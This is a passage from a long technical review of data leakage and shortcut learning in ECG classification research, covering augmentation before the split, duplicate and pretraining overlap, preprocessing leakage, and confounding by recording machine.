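Roy attributes the inflation to the way SMOTE builds its points, because the inflation disappears with class weighting. But applying SMOTE before the split also adds artificial customers to the test set and makes it half leavers, while the class-weighting test set keeps its natural 27%. Judging by the averages for splitting first, the classifiers found about 60% of the leavers and raised false alarms on about 17% of the other customers. On a half-and-half test set, the same performance would give an F1 of about 0.68. Balance therefore accounts for roughly 10 of the 26 points of inflation, and the other 16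 or so come from the artificial points in the test set and the training points related to them.

F1 rose by 15 points for logistic regression, which can only draw a flat boundary between the classes. It rose by 30 for a small neural network, probably because the network can fit the narrow regions that SMOTE fills with synthetic samples.

Roy also scaled the data before the split but applied SMOTE after it. Scaling before the split is formally leakage because the averages include the test customers, but the F1 only rose from 0.5744 to 0.5745. With 7,043 customers, leaving out the test set would barely change the averages. The leakage could matter more with a few dozen patients.

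### A migraine study with two different measures

*Class-Dependent Hybrid Data Augmentation for Multiclass Migraine Classification under Severe Class Imbalance* (Somón Sánchez and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) re-examined two earlier studies of 400 patients, each with one of seven types of migraine. Those studies applied SMOTE before the split and reported accuracies of up to 99.7%. Without leakage or augmentation, the rebuilt classifiers had an average macro-F1 of 0.731, and the best had 0.803.

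As they point out, the difference between 99.7% and 0.803 does not measure the size of the leak, because the first figure is accuracy and the second is macro-F1. On these data, a classifier that always predicted the most common type would have an accuracy of 62% but a macro-F1 of only 0.11.

The two figures may still be more comparable than they look. If the earlier researchers used SMOTE to make all seven classes the same size, as it does by default, their test sets were balanced too. Accuracy on a balanced test set equals the average recall across classes, so if accuracy is 99.7%, macro-F1 must also be close to 1.

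The 99.7% is also suspect because the data barely separate two of the seven types. Sporadic and familial hemiplegic migraine have the same symptoms and differ only in whether a relative has the disease. The strongest network in the new study had F1 scores of only about 0.57 and 0.66 for them. The sporadic type has 14 patients, so matching the biggest class takes about 18 versions of each patient. A classifier can recognise a patient from the other 17 versions much more easily than it can separate the two types.

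SMOTE did not help when it was applied after the split. In the seven-class task, it lowered the average macro-F1 of four conventional classifiers from 0.700 to 0.666. A researcher who augments before splitting can therefore adopt a method that makes the classifier worse.

### Generators that train on the test beats

The error is harder to spot when a generative model makes the new examples, because an artificial beat cannot be traced to particular real beats. A generator trained on all the data has learned the shapes of the test beats and can pass them to the classifier through its output. Splitting the real beats correctly afterwards does not undo this.

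Fusion beats show how this could happen, since nearly all of those in DS2 come from one man. A generator trained on every fusion beat in the database will produce some that look like his. If a researcher adds these to DS1, the classifier trains on approximate copies of beats it will be tested on.

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Neural Network Architectures for Electrocardiogram Classification*, trained a generative adversarial network only on the rare classes of the MIT-BIH database. The network's generator makes artificial beats from random numbers, and its discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The researchers added the artificial beats that the discriminator rated most convincing to the training data. Their best combination of classifiers had an F1 of 0.958.

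They describe an 85/15 split of the real beats and add the artificial ones only to the training part, which is the right order for the classifier. They do not say whether the generator also trained on rare beats from the other 15%. If it did, the discriminator had seen those beats too, and selecting the outputs it scored as most realistic would favour artificial beats that resemble them. The size of any such effect is unknown. A larger problem is that they balanced the split by class and do not mention keeping each patient's beats in only one part.

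### What the ECG papers reveal about the order

*A deep convolutional neural network model to classify heartbeats* (Acharya, Oh and colleagues, 2017) is an early and influential example of augmentation before the split. Acharya and colleagues trained a nine-layer network on the five heartbeat classes after adding artificial beats to even out the classes. They reported accuracies of 94.03% with the augmented data and 89.07% with the original, imbalanced data.

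It is unclear whether the five-point gain is a real benefit of augmentation, because the abstract does not give the order of augmentation and split or the class mix of the test beats. If the team tested on a balanced set in one case and on the natural mix in the other, the baselines would be about 20% and 83%, and the two accuracies would not be comparable. If they split the data after augmentation, versions of the same beat could have appeared in both the training and test sets, which would have raised the higher figure.

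Kachuee and colleagues reported 93.4% accuracy in 2018 on a balanced test set. The database has only 803 F beats, so a balanced five-class test set of more than about 4,000 beats must include artificial ones, even if it uses every real F beat and leaves none for training. Balance doesn't show whether versions of the same beat were in both the training and test sets, because a researcher can split the data first and then augment each part separately.

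Because the test set is balanced, 93.4% is the average recall of the five classes, not the share of beats that the network would label correctly in an ordinary recording. If recall were 93.4% for every class and the errors were spread evenly over the four wrong classes, the precision for F beats would be 93.4% on the balanced set but only about 29% on the whole database with its natural mix of classes.

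Guhdar and colleagues report even higher scores of 99.78% on the MIT-BIH database and 100% on the PTB database. They make seven versions of each beat, including the original, noisy and rescaled ones described above. Others are shifted or warped in time, or have stretches set to zero. They join all seven end to end into one long input, so their augmentation doesn't put versions of the same beat on both sides of the split, even if they augmented before splitting.

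A step that turns each example into exactly one output and uses no other example, such as filtering out noise, can come before or after the split. Researchers can also legitimately average the network's predictions over several versions of a test beat, provided that none of those versions was in training.

The 100% therefore needs another explanation, but the paper doesn't include enough information to identify it. Guhdar and colleagues do not state how they divided the data or whether they kept patients apart. Their table lists 21,890 segments for the MIT-BIH database, which is the size of a random fifth of its beats. One would expect a beat-wise split to give a near-perfect score on the PTB database, where recognising the patient is enough to predict the label.

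Their final system also averages five networks, and they do not explain which data each one trained on. If the five came from five-fold cross-validation, four of them would have trained on each test beat. They take the close agreement between their training and validation curves as a sign that the network did not overfit, but the curves would agree even if it had, because both sets contain the same patients.

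Mousavi and colleagues rule out this error in one sentence, stating that they oversampled only after the split. When a paper has no such statement, the beat counts in its test set may show whether the error occurred. A random fifth of the MIT-BIH database has about 160 F beats, so a results table that lists thousands of them must include artificial ones.

### Splitting by patient after augmenting

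If a researcher has already augmented the whole database, splitting it by patient still prevents leakage from duplicates, noisy copies and overlapping windows, as long as each copy keeps the patient number of its original. All versions of a beat then fall on the same side of the split.

The test set still contains artificial beats and an artificial class balance. In DS2, increasing the 388 F beats to match the 44,259 normal-type beats means making about 114 versions of each. Since 93% of the original F beats come from one man, recall on the enlarged class would mostly measure how well the network handles variations of his beats. Researchers can easily fix this by deleting the artificial beats from the test set before scoring.

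Blends are harder to sort out because a SMOTE beat can have one parent from a training patient and one from a test patient, so it belongs in neither set. Beats from one patient resemble each other, so most of the five nearest neighbours will usually come from the same person. But a patient with fewer than six beats of a class can't supply all five, and some patients in DS2 have only one or two S beats. Putting a mixed blend in training leaks part of a test patient's beat. The safe choice is to delete every blend of two patients, or to discard all the artificial beats and run SMOTE again on the training patients.

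Synthetic beats from a generator trained on all patients don't belong to any one patient, so no split can place them correctly. The researcher has to retrain the generator for every fold, using only that fold's training patients. Leave-one-patient-out cross-validation on the 43 people without pacemakers would require training 43 generators. Class weighting avoids this work because it creates no beats. On Roy's customer data, it did about as well as correctly applied SMOTE, with an F1 of 0.570 compared with 0.579.

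## Duplicates, missing patient identifiers and pretrained models

Researchers can split a dataset by patient only if they know which recordings belong to the same person, and several large ECG collections don't include this information. Even when a dataset has patient numbers, copies of one recording can end up in both the training and test sets. A network may also have already trained on the test patients if its developers pretrained it on an archive that includes them.

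### Recordings without patient numbers

Chapman-Shaoxing-Ningbo is a Chinese collection of 45,152 twelve-lead ECGs whose public release has no patient identifiers, so researchers usually assume that each recording comes from a different person. In *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*, Nathael Altman writes that this assumption is correct for the Chapman-Shaoxing part, which has one recording per person by design. The Ningbo part could include repeat visits, and the release offers no way to check.

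PTB-XL, which does have patient numbers, gives an idea of how much this could matter. The version that Altman used holds 21,799 recordings of 18,869 people, so 2,930 of them are repeat visits. If someone deleted the patient numbers and set aside a random tenth of the recordings for testing, up to about 24% of the test recordings would come from people who were also in training. (The maximum assumes that nobody has more than two recordings.)

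The data that PhysioNet pooled for its 2021 ECG challenge also lack patient identifiers, so Leinonen, Wong and colleagues' *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) could not check them for repeat recordings. Even the number of patients is unknown for 10,330 of the recordings, which came from 11 unnamed Chinese hospitals.

Researchers can sometimes recover the missing patient identifiers. PTB-XL is part of the pool, and its original release still includes them. *Lead-agnostic Self-supervised Learning for Local and Global Representations of Electrocardiogram* (2022) describes a network that recognises people by their ECGs. Its developers trained it on the pooled data, where they could assume only that segments of the same ECG came from the same person, but they tested it on 2,127 pairs of PTB-XL recordings from known patients.

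One popular ready-made heartbeat dataset on Kaggle stores each MIT-BIH beat as a row of voltages followed by a class number. It has no column for the recording or the patient, so researchers can split it only by beat. To split by recording or patient, they need to download the original recordings from PhysioNet and cut out the beats again, keeping the record number with each one.

Without patient identifiers, a researcher can guarantee that the training and test sets share no recordings and, after a search, no near-copies. The researcher can't guarantee that the sets share no patients, so the result is strictly a recording-wise one. Training on Chinese ECGs and testing on German ones would make shared patients very unlikely, but it would also test the model at a new hospital, which is a harder task.

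### Identical recordings

The Shandong Provincial Hospital database, another Chinese collection, does have patient numbers. Leinonen and colleagues selected 23,274 of its recordings and searched them for ones with the same patient number, age, sex, date, length and diagnoses. They found 144 and then compared the signals. Of these, 132 were identical to another recording, and the other 12 may be repeat ECGs from the same day.

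These duplicates can have little effect on measured accuracy. Both copies have the same patient number, so a patient-wise split keeps them together. They make up 0.6% of the Shandong recordings and 0.13% of the full study, which combined five sources. With a random split, they could raise accuracy on the Shandong data by about half a percentage point at most, even if the network would otherwise have misclassified them all. But the search would have missed any copies filed under different patient numbers, which a patient-wise split can't keep together.

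Researchers can find exact duplicates without patient identifiers by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from data that in practice match only if the data are identical. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) describes such a search for overlap between 152,396 training and 9,630 test examples of medical images. Hashing the image files flagged 144 test examples, while hashing the decoded pixels flagged 147, since the same picture can be saved as two different files. For ECGs, researchers should likewise hash the voltages, after converting all recordings to the same units and sampling rate.

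Hashing misses a duplicate if someone has filtered or trimmed one of the copies. Finding these duplicates requires a similarity search, and someone has to check the matches. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) reports a check of 20 flagged medical images. At most one was a true copy, and the other 19 showed the same view of a different patient. ECG searches probably have the same problem, since two healthy people's traces can look much alike.

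Pooled collections make duplicates more likely, because one database may already contain part of another. Apicella and colleagues call these "Frankenstein datasets". They simulated adding datasets that each reused some earlier examples, and a small neural network's accuracy became more inflated as the number of datasets grew. Comparing dataset names is not enough to find duplicates. *NS-Copilot* (2026) describes a group of brain recordings that one model's developers used under nine different identifiers. Leinonen and colleagues handled overlap by merging databases with a common origin, such as PTB and PTB-XL, into one source.

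A patient-wise split can still put relatives in both the training and test sets. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues studied this kind of leakage in brain scans in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (2024). According to Apicella and colleagues' summary, the leakage made little or no difference to most predictions and slightly inflated the score for attention problems.

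### Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome: 142 cases in 66,951 recordings

Altman's study is an example of careful work with data in which some patient numbers are missing. It pools PTB-XL and Chapman-Shaoxing-Ningbo to detect the Wolff-Parkinson-White pattern, whose main sign is a slurred delta wave at the start of the QRS complex. Only 142 of the 66,951 recordings have the pattern, or one positive for every 471 negatives.

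Altman divided the data into ten folds. He used folds 1 to 8, with 115 positives, for development and fold 9, with 13 positives, for occasional checks. Fold 10, with 14 positives, was the test set, which he used once, after fixing every choice. The program stops with an error if a patient number appears in more than one fold. This check guarantees a patient-wise split for PTB-XL but only a recording-wise split for the Chinese recordings.

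He therefore compared all 142 positive recordings with one another, about 10,000 pairs, by the similarity of their average beats and of the short window where the delta wave appears. No pair passed his threshold for near-duplicates, including pairs split between training and test. He acknowledges that two ECGs taken years apart from the same person may not be near-identical, and that he didn't search the negatives, which would have meant comparing more than two billion pairs. Running the same search on PTB-XL patients with known repeat visits would show how many same-patient pairs it misses.

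The unsearched negatives matter less than the positives, but they could still inflate the results. If a patient has a conduction fault that resembles the delta wave, and another of their recordings is in the training set, the detector may learn not to raise a false alarm for that patient.

Altman's main measure is average precision, the mean of the precision values calculated at each true case in a detector's ranked list. A random ranking would score about 0.002. His final system, which combines two detectors built on measurements of the beat's shape, scored 0.595 on the test fold, with an AUC of 0.950. At its chosen threshold it found 8 of the 14 cases and raised 3 false alarms among the 6,699 other recordings. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for average precision runs from 0.35 to 0.85. A convolutional network scored higher on the test fold, but Altman kept the system he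 had chosen in advance, because switching would have meant selecting a model based on 14 test cases.

Altman also measured a leak in the study. He selected the input features from thousands of candidates using all eight development folds, so the cases in each held-out fold influenced the selection. When he repeated the selection inside every fold for two models, average precision fell from 0.727 to 0.613 for one and from 0.740 to 0.610 for the other. This leak does not affect the score on fold 10, because he did not use that fold to select features.

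He also shuffled the labels five times for each detector, and average precision fell to between 0.002 and 0.003. This is weak reassurance, because the detectors had the feature-selection leak and their shuffled scores still fell to the base rate. Shuffling labels among recordings also can't reveal patient overlap, because recordings from the same patient then no longer tend to share a diagnosis.

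Altman also acknowledges limits in the data. Most of the positive PTB-XL labels in the development folds had not been confirmed by a human reader. The system gave few false alarms on a collection from Georgia in the United States, but only two of the 10,344 recordings there have the Wolff-Parkinson-White label, so the system's ability to find cases outside the two original collections is essentially untested.

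### Pretraining on the test patients

Altman also pretrained a network on the unlabelled recordings of folds 1 to 8, leaving out the two folds he had reserved. Pretraining didn't improve average precision, which was 0.625 with it and 0.628 without. Most users of pretrained models can't keep their test recordings out of pretraining in this way, because someone else chose the pretraining data. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate ECG models, notes that MIMIC-IV, a large American hospital archive, is a common choice for pretraining. A model pretrained on it may already have trained on the ECGs of any MIMIC-IV patients later used to test it.

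Pretraining on the test patients' ECGs can make a network represent those ECGs more accurately than new patients' ECGs, even though it can't learn the diagnoses without labels. The small classifier trained on top would then work better for the test patients, so the test score would overestimate performance on new patients, even if the researcher split the labelled data perfectly.

Cavarra, Lovatelli and colleagues (2026), in *PACE-ECG*, disclose a complete overlap of this kind. They pretrained a network on 800,035 ECGs from 161,352 patients in MIMIC-IV. They paired ECGs taken from the same person within 60 days and processed 32 pairs, or 64 ECGs, at a time. The network turns each ECG into a list of numbers, and training reduces this quantity for each ECG:

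loss = −log [ exp(s_partner / 0.3) / Σ exp(s_j / 0.3) ]

Here s is the similarity between two lists, from −1 to 1, s_partner is the similarity to the other ECG of the pair, and the sum runs over all 63 other ECGs. The loss falls as an ECG's list becomes more like its partner's and less like the rest, so training rewards the network for telling patients apart.

The team then froze the network and trained a small classifier on its output to predict which heart attack patients would die or develop heart failure. They split the 8,494 MIMIC-IV patients by person and used one ECG for each, but all of these patients were also in the pretraining archive. Recognising a test patient doesn't reveal the outcome, because the classifier wasn't trained on that patient. The pretraining also used some labels, since the network learned to predict measurements of the waves and two findings from the doctors'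 reports, including atrial fibrillation.

They also tested the classifier, unchanged, on patients from Boston and Atlanta in the Harvard-Emory ECG Database. The table gives the AUC for PACE-ECG and three comparisons: the same network pretrained on two altered copies of one ECG instead of two ECGs from one patient, a much larger published model called DeepECG-SSL, and a network with no pretraining.

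| Outcome | Model | MIMIC-IV | Boston | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | PACE-ECG | 0.788 | 0.769 | 0.732 |
| Death | Pretrained on altered copies | 0.749 | 0.719 | 0.672 |
| Death | DeepECG-SSL | 0.773 | 0.728 | 0.685 |
| Death | No pretraining | 0.747 | 0.650 | 0.659 |
| Heart failure | PACE-ECG | 0.731 | 0.779 | 0.787 |
| Heart failure | Pretrained on altered copies | 0.683 | 0.712 | 0.720 |
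| Heart failure | DeepECG-SSL | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.709 |
| Heart failure | No pretraining | 0.651 | 0.619 | 0.668 |

PACE-ECG's advantage over the network without pretraining was larger outside MIMIC-IV for both outcomes. The advantage should have shrunk if the overlap had been the main source of PACE-ECG's good scores. Its AUC for death was lower in both outside groups, as leakage would produce, but the AUC of the network without pretraining fell more, by about nine or ten points, even though that network had no exposure to the test patients. For heart failure, PACE-ECG did better on the outside groups than on the patients it had been pretrained on.

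These comparisons don't measure the effect of the overlap, because the groups differ in other ways. In MIMIC-IV, 36% of the heart attack patients died during the recorded follow-up, compared with 14% in Boston and 18% in Atlanta. Atlanta is also a better external test than Boston, because the MIMIC-IV patients attended a Boston hospital and some of them could also be in the other Boston archive. Measuring the effect directly would require a second pretraining run without the test patients. The larger task has about 1,700 of them, or 1% of the archive, so removing them would barely reduce the training data.

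### How much unlabelled overlap matters

In forecasting, overlap between pretraining and test data can make a large difference even when the data is unlabelled. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a benchmark that accidentally tested three forecasting models on datasets from their own pretraining. On those datasets, the paper reports that they led the best other models by 47% to 184% in squared error. On the remaining datasets, the best pretrained model led by only 0.3% to 14%. A forecasting model learns to predict later values from earlier ones, so an unlabelled series already contains the values it is tested on. An ECG doesn't contain the cardiologist's label, so overlap probably has a smaller effect on diagnosis.

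In the medical-image study of pretraining contamination, four models did slightly better or slightly worse, with no consistent direction, on test images that had a close match in a large public collection of medical images. But most of the matches that the researchers inspected were images of different patients, so the study provides little evidence about models that have trained on data from the test patients.

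Overlap between pretraining and test data is ordinary leakage if it includes the labels. *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026) distinguishes overlap with and without labels in its audit of models for brain recordings. One model had most likely trained on the signals of ten people who were later test subjects, but not on their labels. Another had trained on the seizure labels of a database that was also used as a test set. PACE-ECG falls between these cases because its training targets, which were derived from reports, covered the test patients but not the outcomes that the team later predicted.

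Researchers who can't repeat the pretraining can at least report any overlap between the pretraining and test data. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for ultrasound models, lists which test datasets each model was pretrained on and marks the results without overlap. It left out three models because their developers hadn't listed their pretraining data.

### Preprocessing fitted on all the data

Researchers often clean, rescale or select data before the split. The harm depends mostly on whether the step uses the labels.

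Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, compared two ways of selecting features from blood samples of 40 people with Parkinson's disease and 19 without. Each sample had 22,277 measurements of gene activity. Selecting the measurements that differed most between the two groups gave an AUC of 0.998 when done on the whole dataset and 0.711 when repeated inside each training fold. Selecting the measurements that varied most, regardless of diagnosis, did not inflate the AUC in this way, even when done before the split.

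With so many measurements and so few people, some measurements will differ between the groups by chance. If none of the 22,277 had anything to do with Parkinson's, about 22 would still pass a significance test with a threshold of one in a thousand. Selecting measurements using the whole dataset favors chance differences that are also present in the test people, so they hold up in the test. Apicella and colleagues mention a well-known study, since retracted, on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people. Its model had no predictive power once others corrected this error.

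Choosing the two leads that best separate patients from controls across the whole database leaks information from the test patients, even when the network reads the raw trace. The table groups common steps by the information they use from the test patients.

| Step before the split | What it takes from the test patients | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling each beat by its own range, or a filter with preset frequencies | Nothing | None |
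| Smoothing a recording, then cutting it into training and test parts | A few voltages at the cut | Minimal, and none with a patient-wise split |
| Subtracting the average of the whole dataset | One or two numbers per lead or feature | Usually negligible |
| Training a denoising network without labels | The shapes of their beats | Probably small, but rarely measured |
| Choosing features or leads by how well they separate the classes | Their diagnoses | Large: 0.11 to 0.13 of average precision for Altman's two models, 0.29 of AUC for the Parkinson's data |

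A fixed filter, such as the 0.5 to 40 Hz band that Altman applied, does not cause leakage. Training a denoising network on every recording is a form of pretraining, and it can leak information from the test patients into the classifier. Training the network only on the training patients avoids this.

Normalisation is nearly harmless when the training and test cases are similar and numerous, as in Roy's customer data. But normalising the training and validation data together can produce a worse network, because the validation error becomes a less reliable guide to when to stop training.

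Normalising with averages that include the test data can hide a classifier's failure when the test set differs systematically from the training data. Apicella and colleagues simulated this by adding an increasing shift to the test examples. Accuracy fell when they normalised with the training averages but stayed stable when the averages included the test data. A similar shift could come from a hospital whose machines record at a different scale. Normalising all the hospitals together is legitimate only if a new hospital will also supply a batch of its own ECGs for normalisation before anyone uses the classifier there.

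## Classes recorded on different machines

When hospitals recorded the ill and healthy people in a database in different ways, a classifier can predict the label from the machine, its filter setting or the layout of the printout. The held-out patients come from the same hospitals, so these differences predict their labels too. The test score can then have little to do with disease, even if no patient's recordings or altered copies of them appear in both the training and test sets.

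Researchers call such a clue a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in one dataset for reasons unrelated to the disease. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives the example of chest drains, which appear on X-rays of people with a collapsed lung. Drains treat the condition, so a network that looks for them finds patients doctors have already treated and misses those who still need help.

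### A classifier that reads only the machine

Suppose a database holds 1,000 ill and 1,000 healthy people. Machine A recorded 950 of the ill and 50 of the healthy, and machine B recorded everyone else. A classifier that labels everyone recorded on machine A as ill and everyone recorded on machine B as healthy is right for 1,900 of the 2,000 people, or 95%. Its recall and precision are also 95%. Patient-wise five-fold cross-validation gives about the same score in every fold, because with 400 people in each test fold, chance typically shifts the score by only about one percentage point. This consistency would probably reassure a reader.

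At a hospital that owns only machine A, the program labels everyone ill. Its accuracy is 50% if half the patients are ill and 5% if one in twenty is. The AUC is 0.5 either way, because every patient gets the same score. At a hospital with only machine B, where one patient in twenty is ill, the program labels everyone healthy, so it is 95% accurate again but misses every case. *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (2022) gives a similar example, in which accuracy falls to 50% once each manufacturer supplies half of each class.

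In practice, networks usually combine the shortcut with real signs of disease. In this database, knowing that a trace came from machine A multiplies the odds of illness by 950/50, or 19. If the trace itself favours "healthy" by ten to one, the combined odds are still 19 to 10 in favour of illness, and the network labels a healthy-looking ECG as ill.

When the classes in a database were recorded on different machines, the machine is a valid clue to the class within that database. A network that ignored it would score worse, so training pushes the network towards this shortcut. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) makes this argument for medical images, and adds that large pretrained networks do not solve the problem because the classifier on top still benefits from using the clue.

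### The Mendeley ECG images

The Pakistani image collection on Mendeley has this problem because of how it was gathered. *ECG Images dataset of Cardiac and COVID-19 Patients* (Khan, Hussain and Malik, 2021) describes the first version, which had 1,937 images and an extra class for COVID-19. The heart attack ECGs came from a cardiac care unit, those of people with a past heart attack or an abnormal heartbeat came from out-patient departments, and the healthy ones came from patients' attendants and visitors. The staff and the room therefore changed with the diagnosis, and the machine settings may have too.

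The "abnormal heartbeat" class also overlaps with the "past heart attack" class, because it consists of people who had recently recovered from COVID-19 and a heart attack and were short of breath.

The heart attack class grew from 77 images in an earlier version to 239 in the 928-image version, while the healthy class shrank from 859 to 284. So at least 162 of the heart attack images must be later additions or copies. If hospitals recorded the additions at another time with other settings, the recording date became another clue to the diagnosis.

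Mhamdi, Dammak and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Diseases Diagnosis and Prediction Using ECG Images*, trained two networks on 741 of the 928 images and tested them on the other 187. Both were about 95% accurate and did best on current and past heart attacks. The team concluded that their approach could generalise to different data, but the test images came from the same collection. They varied the brightness, contrast and colour of the training images, which makes the look of a scan less useful as a clue to the diagnosis but doesn't change the page layout or filter setting.

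Hasan, Hossain and Rahman (2025) reported an accuracy of up to 99.29% on ECG printouts in four classes. The e-Cardiology working group of the European Society of Cardiology criticised the study in a commentary, *ECG Analysis to Predict Cardiovascular Diseases*. The commentary does not name the dataset, but the four classes match those of the Mendeley collection.

The commentary attributes the high score to different settings of the low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes in voltage before the machine prints the trace. The newer ECGs, from 2020, were filtered at 100 Hz and the older ones at 25 Hz. A 25 Hz filter rounds off the sharp peaks of the QRS complex and smooths away muscle noise, so the same heart would give a visibly different trace at the two settings. The leads were also arranged differently on the page.

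The commentary also objects to the classes. Most of the heart attack patients have a raised ST segment that a doctor can see without software. Several people in the "past heart attack" class have one too. If the two classes look alike to a doctor, a network that separates them almost perfectly is probably using something other than what the doctor sees. The abnormal heartbeat class consists mainly of people with a fast heart rate, which any ECG machine can measure.

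The filter explanation is still a hypothesis. According to the commentary, which is marked as personal opinion, the separation "could result from" technical differences. It reports no experiment to test this, such as retraining the network on traces with the same filter. Khan and colleagues state that all their ECGs came from one device, the EDAN SERIES-3. That fits poorly with different recording systems, although one model can print with different filter settings. Duplicates in the heart attack class could also explain part of the 99.29%.

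Image size is another possible clue. *An Intelligent ECG-Based Tool for Diagnosing COVID-19 via Ensemble Deep Learning Techniques* reports sizes from 952 × 1232 to 2213 × 1572 pixels for the first version. These two sizes have different proportions, so shrinking every image to the same square, as Mhamdi and colleagues did, distorts the letters and grid lines by different amounts. If size varies with class, a network can use the grid to predict the class.

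### Healthy people from one database, patients from another

Some researchers create the same problem by combining databases. *Inter-Patient Congestive Heart Failure Detection Using ECG-Convolution-Vision Transformer Network* takes all its healthy heartbeats from 18 people in one PhysioNet database and all its heart failure beats from 15 people in another. The network is tested on patients it was not trained on, but they come from the same two databases, so it can get the diagnosis right by recognising the database.

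A classifier should easily recognise which machine made a recording. The healthy recordings have 128 measurements per second and the heart failure recordings have 250, so the healthy recordings cannot contain frequencies above 64 Hz, while the heart failure recordings can contain frequencies up to 125 Hz. Converting both to a common rate does not restore the missing frequencies, so any activity above 64 Hz would still separate ill from healthy. Filtering out frequencies above 40 Hz in both databases would remove this clue but not others, such as the noise of each recorder.

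The healthy and ill groups also differ in their mix of men and women. *CNN and SVM-Based Models for the Detection of Heart Failure*, which uses the same pair of databases, lists 13 women and 5 men in the healthy group and 4 women and 11 men in the ill group. A classifier that labelled every man ill and every woman healthy would be right for 24 of the 33 people, or 73%, compared with 55% for one that always answered "healthy".

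Butler (2019), in *New AI neural network approach detects heart failure from a single heartbeat*, announced that a network from a team including a University of Surrey researcher was 100% accurate at detecting heart failure. The European Society of Cardiology published a "cautionary treatise" in response. The first thing to check about any such score is whether the healthy and ill recordings came from the same place.

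### A network that names the source of an ECG

A classifier can use this kind of shortcut only if the source of a recording is recognisable from the ECG and correlates with the diagnosis. Leinonen and colleagues tested the first condition on 103,438 ECGs that they had pooled from five sources. They trained a network to identify the source using 70% of the recordings and tested it on the other 30%.

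| Information given to the network | Accuracy in naming the source |
|---|---|
| ECG, age and sex | 96.9% |
| ECG, age, sex and diagnoses | 97.3% |
| Diagnoses only | 62.5% |
| None (always name the largest source) | 42.4% |

The diagnoses alone predict the source 20 points better than the baseline, so the mix of labels differs between sources. Atrial flutter is the most extreme case. Of the 8,473 recordings with that label, 8,060 (95%) come from the Chapman-Shaoxing and Ningbo source, which supplies only 38% of the recordings without the label. A network that identified the source perfectly and used nothing else to predict atrial flutter would therefore have an AUC of about 0.79 on the pooled data.

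Flutter is over four times as common as atrial fibrillation in that source, while fibrillation is more common than flutter in each of the other four. This difference may come more from the labelling than from the patients.

The experiment does not show which feature reveals the source. The recordings differ in length, and Leinonen and colleagues padded short ones with zeros to about 16 seconds, so the amount of padding may be a clue. The network also received each patient's age, and the Shandong patients are about ten years younger on average than the others. The split did not keep each patient's recordings together, so recognising a patient could also reveal the source. But most patients have only one recording, so this can't explain much of the 96.9%.

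The experiment also does not show that a network trained to diagnose disease would use the source. Leinonen and colleagues recommend source classification as a routine check, and it works well as a warning. Their separate cross-validation experiments measure how much performance falls on data from a new source.

### Measuring whether a classifier uses the machine

Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *PhysioTRACE*, using 8,888 PTB-XL ECGs from the two most common machines at one site. On one machine 82% of the ECGs were normal, compared with 29% on the other, so the machine alone is a good predictor of whether an ECG is normal.

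They passed the ECGs through two large pretrained networks, ECGFounder and CLEF-Small, and trained simple classifiers on the output to tell normal from abnormal. They trained one classifier on the unweighted data and a control on the same ECGs, weighted to remove the link between machine and diagnosis. They tested both on the same held-out patients, weighting the test ECGs to preserve, remove or reverse the link. The table gives the AUC.

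| Pretrained network | Classifier | Link as in the data | No link | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECGFounder | Ordinary | 0.943 | 0.910 | 0.878 |
| ECGFounder | Control | 0.936 | 0.914 | 0.895 |
| CLEF-Small | Ordinary | 0.903 | 0.845 | 0.790 |
| CLEF-Small | Control | 0.884 | 0.856 | 0.831 |

A normal patient-wise test would give scores close to those in the first column. Removing the link lowered the ordinary classifiers' AUC by 0.033 and 0.058, far less than the drop in the machine-only example. These classifiers had also learned a lot about the ECG.

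The controls also performed worse, probably because the two machines' patients differ in how hard they are to diagnose. So a fairer measure of the shortcut is how much more the ordinary classifier's performance fell than the controls' between the first and last columns, which was 0.023 for ECGFounder and 0.060 for CLEF-Small.

The differences between machines here go beyond hardware. A classifier given only each patient's age, sex and year of recording had an extra loss of 0.061, as large as CLEF-Small's. The hospital presumably used the machines in different years and for different kinds of patient.

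A network can also contain information about the machine without relying on it. Among ECGs with the same diagnosis, Mussabayeva and colleagues could identify the machine from ECGFounder's output with an AUC of 0.96 and from CLEF-Small's with an AUC of 0.90, but the classifier using CLEF-Small relied more on this information. How accurately a source can be identified, as in Leinonen's experiment, is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the source does.

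Recording ECGs on different machines does little harm if the machine is unrelated to the diagnosis. On a second pair of machines, where the odds of a normal ECG were nearly equal, the extra loss was 0.00007. *Generalizability of electrocardiographic artificial intelligence* reports that models built on ECGs from one manufacturer's system, GE MUSE, also worked on ECGs from another's, EPIPHANY, even though manufacturers typically filter the signal differently.

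### Hiding the heartbeat

A simple check is to remove everything that could show disease and see whether the network can still classify what is left. For printouts, that means covering the traces and training on the margins and printed text. On the 928 Mendeley images, a network without useful information should score about 31%, the share of the largest class. With 187 test images, a score above about 37% would be unlikely to occur by chance. Researchers have to remove duplicates first, because the network could recognize a copied page by its margins.

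For digital recordings, the researcher can give the classifier only the short stretch between the T wave and the next P wave. A heart attack should be very hard to recognise from that stretch, so a high score would suggest that the classifier is using noise from the recorder. The test is less useful for atrial fibrillation and flutter, which are visible between beats.

Chance performance on the margins rules out only cues in the margins. A difference in filters affects the trace itself. Testing the commentary's hypothesis would require converting the printed traces to voltages, low-pass filtering them all somewhat below 25 Hz and retraining the network. A raised ST segment survives that filter, so a large fall in accuracy would suggest that the network had relied on the sharpness of the trace.

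Rescaling does not remove every difference between recording machines. In the study described in *Electrocardiogram-based mortality prediction in patients with COVID-19 using machine learning*, the hospitals used different filter settings, and the team normalised the data per hospital to reduce the effect. Normalising can even out the voltage scale, but it can't restore frequencies that a filter has removed.

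### Matching the classes by machine

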